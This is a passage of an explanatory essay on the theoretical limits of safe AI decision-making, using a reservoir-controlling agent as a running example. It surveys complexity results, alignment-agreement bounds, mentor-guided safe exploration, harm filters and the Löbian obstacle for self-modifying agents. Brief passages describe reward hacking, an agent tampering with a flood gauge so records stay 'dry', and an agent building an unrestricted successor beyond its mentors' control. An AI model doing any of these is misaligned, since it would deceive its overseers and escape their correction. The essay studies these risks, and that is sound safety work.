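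The difficulty depends on the shape of the network. Suppose the network is a chain of 24 hourly water levels, each with ten possible values and each depending only on the level before it. The agent can work along the chain in about 24 × 10² = 2,400 steps instead of checking all 10²⁴ combinations of levels. No such shortcut works for every network. Designers can delete arrows until the network is simple enough, but this may leave out a cause that matters, such as a tributary that floods only when snow melts.

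Another fast method gives good approximations as long as no probability in the network is too close to zero. This condition is awkward for safety because the events the town most wants to predict are rare.

### Deciding without seeing everything

An agent that can't see the whole state of the river has to base its choices on past observations. Sometimes it should act just to learn more, for example by opening a gate slightly to find out whether something is blocking the channel. Finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps in such an environment is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

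Stenseke illustrates another result with a kindergarten that has more children than babysitters. A babysitter who watches one child loses track of the others, who keep moving and may misbehave. The reservoir's owners would have a similar problem if they had one drone to look for debris at 30 gates. Finding the best way to divide attention is PSPACE-hard, even when every change is fully predictable. Telling whether the best policy earns any reward at all is also PSPACE-hard, so no fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result, such as half.

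### Following rules

Following a rule can take much less computation. If a table lists the right action for every situation, the agent only has to look it up. An agent that follows the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", could compare each action with each of its own preferences. With 30 actions and five preferences, it would make 150 comparisons. The Golden Rule is a poor rule for a computer that manages a reservoir, because the computer may have no preferences about floods.

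Stenseke points out that looking up a rule works only if the agent recognises the situation correctly and the listed action is right in every situation of that kind. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" translates fairly well into avoiding collisions, but for a classroom robot, the list of things that could hurt somebody may be endless. Much of the computation a rule saves therefore has to happen earlier, when somebody works out the rule.

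These results support the conclusion that no machine can find the best action in every moral problem within a reasonable time. Apart from the undecidable problems and the counting argument about the oracle, they rest on the conjecture that P ≠ NP or on similar conjectures about harder classes. They describe how the work grows as problems get larger, so they don't rule out a machine that solves a small problem perfectly. For example, with 30 gates and a simulator it can trust, the reservoir agent can find the best setting for the next hour with 42 minutes to spare.

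### Agreeing on what is good

The agent and the people it serves also have to agree on which outcomes are good. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation among *N* agents, some human and some AI, about *M* tasks. Each task has up to *D* possible states and an objective that gives each state a score from 0 to 1. The agents may start with different priors (probabilities for the states) and different private information. They tell one another the scores they expect and update their beliefs based on what they hear. They have agreed when, for every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most *ε*, with probability greater than 1 − *δ*.

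For two agents and one task, Nayebi (2025), an early version of the paper, gives the number of messages that is enough as

*O(D + 1/(ε²δ²))*

where *O* means "up to a constant factor". Suppose the reservoir's owner and the agent want to agree on how safe tonight's plan is, with *ε* = *δ* = 0.1. The second term is then 10,000. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the river, *D* is 2³⁰ and the total is about 1.07 billion messages, ignoring constants. At one message a second, the conversation would take 34 years. With 100 such facts, *D* is 2¹⁰⁰ and the total is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even at a billion messages a second, that would take 40 trillion years.

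The owner and the agent need nearly all these messages to bring their priors together. If they start with the same prior, the *D* term disappears, and 10,000 messages are enough for any number of states. At one message a second, that takes less than three hours. An AI that has learned from the same river records as its owner may be much closer to this case than to the worst case.

The formula is also an upper bound, so this many messages are enough, but fewer may be too. Showing that agreement is hard requires a lower bound on what every method needs. Nayebi proves that, for some tasks and priors, any method needs at least about *MN²* log(1/*ε*) bits, a bound that doesn't contain *D*. For the owner and the agent, it comes to about 13 bits, again ignoring constants, so the gap between what is known to be necessary and what is known to be enough is huge.

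*D* does appear in a lower bound for a narrower class of methods. In these, each bit of a message can shift the evidence by only a limited factor, and the agents first have to build a common prior in a particular way. They then need at least about

*MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))*

bits in the worst case, where *ν* measures how far apart the priors are. If *ν* is 0.01 and *D* is 2³⁰, this comes to about 43 million bits, or five megabytes. Two computers could exchange that in a second, but a person could not. With *D* = 2¹⁰⁰, no computers could do it either.

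Nayebi concludes from the general lower bound that encoding "all human values" is intractable. This is true if people have an astronomical number of separate values, such as one for each state of the world. But for ten values, a thousand people and one AI, the general bound is only about 33 million bits, or four megabytes. The bound is therefore a reason to keep the list of values short, as Nayebi recommends, but it doesn't show that a list of ordinary length is intractable to encode.

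So far, the agents in this model have had unlimited computing power. Nayebi also considers bounded agents, which estimate one another's beliefs by drawing samples. His bound on their running time grows exponentially with *D*. In one example, two bounded agents share a prior, accept *ε* = *δ* = ½ and must converse so that an observer could barely tell their conversation from one between unbounded agents. The number of steps in the bound has about 19 trillion digits. That makes this method hopeless, but the result is another upper bound, so it does not rule out a better one.

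A lower bound for bounded agents implies that if two priors differ by only *ν*, sampling methods of this type may need about 1/*ν* samples before the first message. If the owner and the agent disagree only about a crack in the dam that has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, they may need a million samples before the crack comes up. Nayebi infers that "reward hacking", in which an AI earns a high score in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space. The result shows that sampling will leave gaps, but whether an agent exploits them depends on the agent. It better supports Nayebi's practical advice to concentrate on the states that matter most for safety, since an engineer who is worried about a crack can ask about it directly.

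Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideally rational agents, it can only be harder for real ones. This is reasonable when the task and priors are the same. But the lower bounds use tasks and priors constructed to be difficult, and the owner's disagreement with the agent may be much milder. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the two could agree that the town is safe and both be wrong.

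### What the refuted hypothesis changes

People often take "NP-hard" to mean "takes exponential time". The main support for this was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the problem 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "gate 4 is open, or gate 9 is shut, or gate 17 is open", and the question is whether some setting of the gates satisfies them all. The hypothesis held that, for some fixed *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables (here, gates).

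In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The running time of its algorithm is roughly 2 raised to a power proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. NP-hardness alone is therefore no longer a good reason to think that a problem takes exponential time.

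Some NP-hard problems may still take that long. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the algorithm doesn't speed up Subset Sum or Traveling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for Subset Sum and 2ⁿ for Traveling Salesman.

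The agent at the reservoir would face Subset Sum if each gate released a fixed amount and the agent had to release an exact total. For 60 gates, a search that takes 2ⁿᐟ² steps would need 2³⁰ steps, or about 18 minutes at a million steps a second. Trying all 2⁶⁰ combinations would take about 36,500 years. The faster method is usable even though it is also exponential, so it is worth calculating the actual number of steps before rejecting an exponential algorithm.

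OpenAI's new 3-SAT algorithm won't speed up the reservoir agent. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, which practical 3-SAT solvers already use. This method derives a new condition from each dead end so that the solver avoids similar ones.

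P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and the new running time is far from polynomial, so an NP-hardness proof remains strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Stenseke assumed P ≠ NP, not the refuted hypothesis, so those results stand. The refutation also doesn't change Nayebi's lower bounds on communication, which hold even for agents with unlimited computing power, or reduce the number of questions an agent must ask an oracle whose answers follow no pattern.

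### When the hard cases are rare

All these hardness results concern the worst case, which may rarely occur. Fortnow is confident that P ≠ NP, but notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that solvers could still "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". For example, if the reservoir's 60 gates form three groups of 20 identical gates, only the number open in each group matters. That leaves 21³ = 9,261 settings, and the simulator can test them all in a hundredth of a second.

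However, a guarantee also depends on when the hard cases occur. A solver that fails once in 10,000 hours fails about every 14 months. A failure on a dry day would do no harm, because almost any setting keeps the town safe. But the problem is likely to be hardest in a complicated storm, when many releases interact and few settings work. An attacker who could falsify the gauge readings might also choose ones that make the solver run out of time. The owners should therefore measure the failure rate in severe storms rather than over all hours, and give the agent a safe setting to fall back on.

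### Settling for less than the best

Any setting that keeps the town dry is good enough, even if a better one exists. If one setting in a thousand keeps it dry, an agent that tests settings at random will find one after about a thousand tries, which takes a thousandth of a second. Doubling the number of gates doesn't change the number of tries needed if the proportion of safe settings stays the same.

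In an extreme storm, though, perhaps only one setting of the 60 gates would work. If the river had no regularity to exploit, finding that setting could take the full 36,500 years. Settling for a good enough setting saves time only if the standard is easy to meet. Keeping every gauge below its red line is already a good-enough standard, and deciding whether any setting meets a standard of this kind can be NP-hard.

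Simple shortcuts, such as judging the gates one at a time, may also give terrible results. Some approximation methods have a proven limit on how far they can fall short of the best outcome, but that limit may be large. If the best outcome is worth 100 and the method guarantees only 50, someone must decide whether 50 is acceptable. Stenseke mostly sets approximation aside for this reason, so the conclusion about perfect machines does not rule out imperfect ones that are good enough.

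### Avoiding harm

Avoiding harm also looks easier than maximising benefit, and this has some formal support. Stenseke cites 2020 work by Lindner and colleagues on how hard it is to judge whether a given plan is morally permissible. Checking the plan's actions against rules takes time proportional to the length of the input. The problem is coNP-complete for principles based on avoiding harm and PSPACE-complete for utilitarianism, which requires the plan with the best overall consequences.

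Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains harder problems than coNP, so avoiding harm is probably easier. But if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves a coNP-complete problem either. An agent saves the most computation by checking actions against a rule without working out what they will cause. The lock that enforces the 20-gate rule, for example, only has to count open gates. The agent can therefore follow a strict rule even when its main search runs out of time, although obeying the rule won't by itself keep the town from flooding.

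### The best program for a given machine

If perfect decisions cost too much, designers need another standard for judging an agent. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one in 1995, called bounded optimality. It asks for the best program that a given machine can run, and counts the time the program spends thinking as part of its performance. In symbols, the best program is

*l\* = argmax V(l, M, E, U)*, over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run

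where *E* is the class of environments the agent may face, *U* measures how good the results are, and *V* is the expected value of *U* when *M* runs *l* in those environments.

Suppose a flood will crest in ten minutes. One program takes 18 minutes to test all 2³⁰ settings, then uses the best one. Another tests random settings for nine minutes and uses the best it has found. The second program is better on this computer because the first is still searching when the flood crests. On a computer twice as fast, the first program is better, because it finds the best setting in nine minutes.

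Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always achievable. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best. But finding the best program may be even harder than finding the best gate setting, because the designer has to search through programs instead of settings. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, once the problems are complex enough, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any program does on the original machine.

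A bounded-optimal program makes the best use of its computer, but it may still not be good enough. Because *V* is an average, the best program might allow a rare flood in exchange for more summer water, unless *U* penalizes floods heavily enough. Even the best program for a weak computer might flood the town every ten years. The owners would then need a faster computer, or a second spillway to make the decisions easier.

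## Learning where some mistakes cannot be undone

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent may lack information it needs. Suppose the dam also has two old, unlabeled valves. A storm is coming, and the agent must open one. One drains water safely through a tunnel, but the other bursts an old embankment and permanently floods the town. The valves look alike, and the agent's data would be the same whichever one was safe.

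The agent receives the same readings whichever valve is dangerous, so it opens the left valve with the same probability *p* in both worlds, however long it computes. The chance of disaster is *p* if the left valve is dangerous and 1 − *p* if the right valve is. These chances add up to 1, so the worse of them is at least one half. Tossing a coin makes both exactly one half, so no strategy can do better in the worst case.

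An engineer might remember that the safe valve is on the left in nine out of ten dams of this type. Opening the left valve would then have only a 10% chance of flooding the town. But the agent can't find out which valve is safe by experiment, because the only way to test a valve is to open it, which could flood the town.

Hutter described the same problem in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) as a choice between heaven and hell. In each of two environments, the agent's first output decides whether all its later rewards are 1 (heaven) or 0 (hell). The output that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so no single system does well in both.

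### Regret and traps

Researchers usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is the expected total reward of the best policy for its environment minus the agent's own. Suppose an agent earns one point for every hour that a town stays dry. If it floods the town only while it is learning, its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than time. But if the agent opens the wrong valve in its first hour and the town floods permanently, it loses a point every hour from then on, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

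Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap more formally as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time once the agent reaches it. Most proofs of sublinear regret assume that there are no traps or that the environment resets after each attempt. Other proofs compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this standard counts an agent as successful even when it is stuck in a state where every action is equally bad.

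Hutter suggested a similar standard, which counts the fatal choice between heaven and hell as just one wrong decision. He thought this was fairer to a system that had too little information to choose correctly. It may be fair to the agent, but it does not prevent irreversible harm such as the flooding of the town.

The assumption that mistakes can be repaired is hard to avoid. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that repeatedly picks an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. They proved that the agent's expected performance approaches the best possible from its current position. To prove that its regret is sublinear, they also had to assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

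### What thorough exploration costs

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) showed that even the goal of eventually doing well from one's current position is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best possible from its current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. The proof assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action that keeps the agent close to the maximum reward forever.

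Under these assumptions, the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has opened all 30 gates at record water levels five times and never does so again. In some possible environment, everything has gone exactly as in the real one so far, but a sixth try would bring maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes the sixth try is far from optimal there, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

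If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of destroying the dam, the dam has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. More generally, Cohen and colleagues proved that every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means, roughly, that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause the event. They call an agent incapacitated when its own destruction is inaccessible to it. Inaccessibility could be good in the dam's case, because the owners might reinforce the dam so well that no gate setting can destroy it.

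The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up on asymptotic optimality. For example, one of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and accepted that he might be missing out on flying.

Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, can make a similar choice. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the choice with a simplified agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. Trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the expected value of trying again is at most about 0.455. That is less than the 0.5 it can get from the other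 action, so it does better to stop exploring.

How well such caution works depends on the agent's prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, they can construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it, as long as the policy's expected rewards don't fall too close to zero. With a prior like this, an agent controlling a reservoir might keep every gate shut as a storm approaches because it believes that opening one would mean receiving no reward ever again.

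### Asking an advisor

If an agent can't safely explore, someone who already knows the dangers can explore for it. Kosoy's agent may hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. Meeting these conditions takes much less than expertise, and the agent can learn to do better than the advisor.

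The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor. Before it acts, it looks for an action that the advisor might take under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If there is no such action, it delegates to the advisor. With the two valves, the agent might have one hypothesis in which the left valve is safe and the advisor opens it, and another in which the right valve is safe and the advisor opens that one. No action fits both hypotheses, so the agent delegates. When the advisor opens the left valve, the agent can discard the second hypothesis without having taken a risk itself.

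Kosoy proved that the agent's regret is sublinear in the planning horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on regret grows eightfold and the number of delegations about doubles. However, the bound may take a very long time to become useful. For *N* hypotheses and a horizon of *H* steps, the worst-case bound on regret per step is proportional to

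*N*³ᐟ² / *H*¹ᐟ⁴

The agent can lose at most one point per step, so the bound is informative only when it falls below one point. With 100 hypotheses and all the bound's other factors set to 1, this happens only when *H* exceeds 10¹² steps, which is more than 100 million years for an agent that acts every hour. The agent may learn much faster than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

All of this relies on the advisor. If the advisor opens the dangerous valve by mistake, the town floods. If the damage from a mistake appears only later, the agent may conclude that the action is safe and repeat it. The true environment also has to be among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose a valve is safe in summer but bursts when the river is frozen, and no hypothesis includes ice. After watching the advisor open the valve in July, the agent might open it in January, which the advisor would never have done.

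Kosoy's proof also requires a finite number of states, whereas a river is never in exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues let the agent learn from similar states. Their agent takes an action on its own if the mentor has shown it that action in a state close enough to the current one. Otherwise, it asks for help. They proved that its regret and number of questions are sublinear, even with traps and infinitely many states.

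The agent starts out knowing nothing about the environment, but it must be able to tell which states are similar. The proof also assumes "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as safe in a similar state. At the reservoir, this assumption fails if 10.0 metres of water is harmless but 10.1 metres reaches a crack in the dam, unless the agent's measure of similarity takes the crack into account. Without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a mentor.

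The number of questions depends heavily on how many numbers describe the state. With *n* numbers and *T* steps, it grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ten years of hourly decisions make 87,600 steps. If the state is a single river gauge reading, the agent asks about 5,100 questions over that time, ignoring constant factors, or one every 17 hours. With 12 gauges, it asks about 56,500, or nearly two every three hours. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but the owners would have to keep a human operator on call for decades.

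Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, who may be far from perfect. If the mentor would have flooded the town, the agent incurs no regret by flooding it too.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) does without a mentor by letting the agent abstain. It shows that an algorithm that always acts in the first round can suffer infinite expected regret. If every situation is very different from anything the agent has seen, the agent cannot explore safely, and sublinear regret is impossible. But if situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a cautious agent can achieve sublinear regret. The agent has to know in advance that abstaining is safe. This is often true for a surgical robot, which can stop and wait, but not for an agent managing a reservoir in a storm, because the water rises while it abstains.

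### Avoiding whatever has never happened

The owners may not be able to list every disaster they want to prevent. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids causing events that have never happened before, even if no one has described them. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold *β*, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models. A mentor sometimes takes over, either because the mentor might do much better or because every option has a worst case of zero reward.

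The proof uses a doomed copy of the true world, which is identical to it until some event *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as *E* has never happened, no observation can tell the copy from the original. If *β* is high enough, the copy stays among the agent's models, and causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero. So the agent does something else or calls the mentor. The probability that it never causes *E* for the first time is at least

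*1 − (1 − β)/(cw)*

where *w* is the initial probability of the true world, and *c* is the probability of the doomed copy divided by *w*. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires *β* to be 99.99999%. The owners can't calculate this exactly, because they don't know which model is true and therefore don't know *w*. They can only make *β* very high and accept a very timid agent.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of calling the mentor falls to zero. The agent needs a mentor who won't cause the disaster, but the mentor doesn't have to recognise it. For instance, an operator may never have opened the gates in some disastrous order simply because that order is complicated. If the mentor does cause a disaster, it is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agent repeating it.

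The theorem also requires the true world to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this nearly certain by including every world a computer could simulate, but then nobody can run the agent in practice.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to produce this caution. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −*L* is possible. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With *L* = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 forever is enough to trigger this, because even if everything else goes perfectly, the expected value is at most

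*0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000 = −1.002*

They proved that if *L* is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes an event with a short enough description before a mentor does. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's formula, this result doesn't depend on the probability the agent initially assigns to the true world. But each extra bit in the event's description doubles the *L* required, and a large *L* weakens the other half of the guarantee, that the agent learns to match its best mentor.

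To measure this, Ebtekar and Cohen add up the squares of the agent's shortfalls against the best mentor over *T* steps. Their bound on this sum includes the term 6(*L* + 1)²*T*²ᐟ³. Each shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can never exceed *T*. With *L* = 1,000, the bound is uninformative until *T* passes about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. An agent that acts once a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to take that many steps.

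Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other problems. No computer can run the agent exactly. Its mentors have to stay safe even in situations that the agent or another mentor created. The agent also avoids good events that have never happened before, such as preventing a flood that no mentor could have prevented. It might also build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor may be powerless to stop.

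### Putting a number on the harm

Another approach lets an agent propose actions but blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. The average of their risk estimates might be too low, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one.

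Suppose three theories give different chances that opening a valve will flood the town:

| Theory | Current probability of the theory | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| The tunnel is sound | 90% | 0.1% |
| The tunnel leaks | 8% | 5% |
| The tunnel has collapsed | 2% | 60% |

The average risk is about 1.7%, which the owners might accept in an emergency. The cautious estimate is 60%, because one theory that is still plausible predicts a risk that high.

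Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If *α* is less than *δ* times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the highest estimate among the kept theories is never below the true risk. Suppose the true theory started with a probability of at least 20%, and the owners accept a 5% chance that the bound will fail. Then *α* must be below 1%, and the owners keep all three theories. Setting *α* to 5% would drop the collapsed tunnel and lower the estimate to 5%, but the owners could no longer claim 95% confidence.

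Instead of relying on an advisor, this method assumes that the prior gives the true theory some weight. If it gives the true theory none, and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the agent's beliefs converge on the theories in the prior that fit the data most closely. Such a theory can closely fit years of ordinary water levels and still be wrong about the one valve where a mistake can't be undone.

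Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent with ten actions, any of which could "explode" if its reward was too high. When *α* was close to 0, the filter blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When *α* was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the filter did about as well as one that used the average risk. In this small test, the bound therefore didn't give the agent a clearly better trade-off between risk and reward.

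The agent must also learn about harm from records that may be wrong. If the flood gauge sticks at "dry", the theory that harm means a *recorded* flood will fit the data better than the theory that harm means a real one. While the gauge works, both theories fit equally well, so a small enough *α* keeps both on the list. If the theory about real floods also counts tampering with the gauge as harm, the filter can block the first attempt to tamper with the gauge.

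Computing these probabilities exactly is usually intractable, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the network itself might be dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, without rewarding it for what its predictions cause. To do serious harm, such a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that very few predictors do this, and that nothing in the training favours them.

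Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. To take invented numbers, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The paper argues that *C* and *R* are small but does not measure them.

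The theorem also measures danger by what a perfect reasoner would believe from the same data, which may differ from the actual danger. If the data don't distinguish the two valves, even a perfect reasoner would give each a 50% chance of flooding the town. A filter would then block both valves, and the town would be safe only if the reservoir could hold the storm water.

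## Keeping a guarantee when the agent changes

Kosoy's agent keeps the same program however much it learns, so one theorem can cover everything it will ever do. But most software changes. The reservoir's contractor might retrain the agent on last winter's storms or send a patch, and an agent that can write code might rewrite itself or build a successor. A proof about the old program may not apply to the new one. If somebody changes one number in the lock from 20 to 30, the proof is still correct about the old program, but that program no longer runs the gates.

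Jilk points out that developers need a separate proof for every modification. If a proof takes two months and they release a patch every week, after a year they have 52 new versions and six proofs. Agents that learn are even harder to verify, because the proof has to cover what they would learn from every possible history. Chip makers can manage proofs because they have built processors before, so the specification hardly changes once design begins. Jilk expects the design of a general intelligence to keep changing, since nobody has built one.

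The lock avoids much of this work, but it has no effect on a successor that the agent runs on another machine. Jilk suggests that every successor could be required to use the same filter as the original. The successor would then need the same inputs and outputs, with the same meanings, so the reservoir agent couldn't build one that controls a 31st gate. It is also unclear whether a program could always recognise that a series of actions amounts to installing the filter.

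### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that builds its own successors could check them itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property "tiles" if it repeats from one version of an agent to the next.

Suppose the reservoir agent has a proof system *T* and takes an action only after finding a proof in *T* that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. To approve the successor, it might reason as follows:

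1. The successor takes an action only if it has found a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. If *T* contains a proof that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can confirm the first step by reading the successor's program. The second step looks harmless, but the agent has to prove it in *T*, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. Write *Prov(φ)* for "*T* contains a proof of *φ*". For any statement *φ*, and any *T* that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

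*If T proves that Prov(φ) implies φ, then T proves φ.*

Let *φ* be "opening all 30 gates on a dry afternoon is safe". If *T* could prove the second step for this action (if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true), then by Löb's theorem it could also prove *φ*. If *T* could prove the second step for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, and the agent could do anything. A useful proof system therefore can't prove the second step in general. It can prove it for actions that it can already prove safe, but then the agent has to check each of the successor's actions in advance, and there is little point in building a successor.

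Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves that *Prov(φ)* implies *φ*, and add to *T* the assumption that *φ* is false. The enlarged system proves that *T* contains no proof of *φ*. If *T* contains no proof of *φ*, assuming that *φ* is false can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means the assumption that *φ* is false contradicts *T*, so *T* proves *φ*.

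None of this suggests that *T* is unreliable. Mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic prove only true statements, but they need assumptions beyond those axioms to prove it. The agent would likewise need assumptions beyond *T* to prove the same of *T*, but it has only *T* to reason with.

### Weaker logic or less certainty

One way around the obstacle is to give each generation a weaker proof system than the last. Let *T₁* be a proof system *T₀* plus the assumption that whatever *T₀* proves is true, let *T₂* add the same assumption about *T₁*, and so on. An agent that uses *T₁₀₀* can approve a successor that uses *T₉₉*, because *T₁₀₀* includes the assumption that whatever *T₉₉* proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses *T₉₈*.

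The sequence ends at *T₀*, which can't approve a successor by this method. If the reservoir agent replaced itself every week, it would reach *T₀* in less than two years. Starting at a higher number only delays this. The owners could install a stronger system from time to time, but then the agent would depend on people who already trust that system. Jilk notes that the solutions from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and from the mathematician Nik Weaver, all limit what the agent or its successors can do.

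Another approach is to replace proof with probability. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on a related problem, Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in that theorem. They showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, as long as it knows them only approximately. If the probability of *φ* is strictly between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it is in that range.

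To see why "approximately" matters, let *G* be the sentence "The probability of *G* is less than one half." If the system gave *G* a probability below one half, it would be certain that it had done so, and would therefore give *G* a probability of 1. If it gave *G* a probability above one half, it would be certain that *G* is false and give it a probability of 0. Both cases lead to contradictions, so the probability must be exactly one half. The system can know this value to any number of decimal places, but it can't be certain that the probability is exactly one half.

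The approach loses a little precision and is also hard to apply, because the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no practical way to calculate them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the system as computationally infeasible. It also recounts that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle for agents that reason probabilistically, but it doesn't show that they would have good reason to trust their successors.

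### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A self-improving agent needs such general trust because it can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do. If it could predict everything the successor would do, it would already be as smart. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and call reasoning that respects it "Vingean reflection". The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had to reason this way. They couldn't predict its moves, but the Alignment Forum article *Vingean reflection* explains that they knew how it searched through possible games and could justifiably believe that it was trying to win.

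In the theory of tiling agents, this becomes a rule about what an agent may say about its successor. The agent may say "For every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then *b* is safe", but it may not rely on knowing a specific action in advance, such as that the successor will open gate 12 at noon. Löb's theorem makes the permitted kind of statement hard to prove.

Fallenstein and Soares therefore offer a research direction rather than a finished solution. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they reject expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, because it does not satisfy the principle. They instead review work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors, which they consider the best available model of such abstract reasoning. But they think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, so even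 a complete solution for proof-based agents might not transfer to real ones.

Demski and colleagues went back to expected utility and sketched first results. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would be in. One version chooses a complete policy at the start. If rewards depend only on how the agent behaves, and not on how it thinks, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could get the same result by choosing the modified behaviour at the start. But it has to plan for every situation in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

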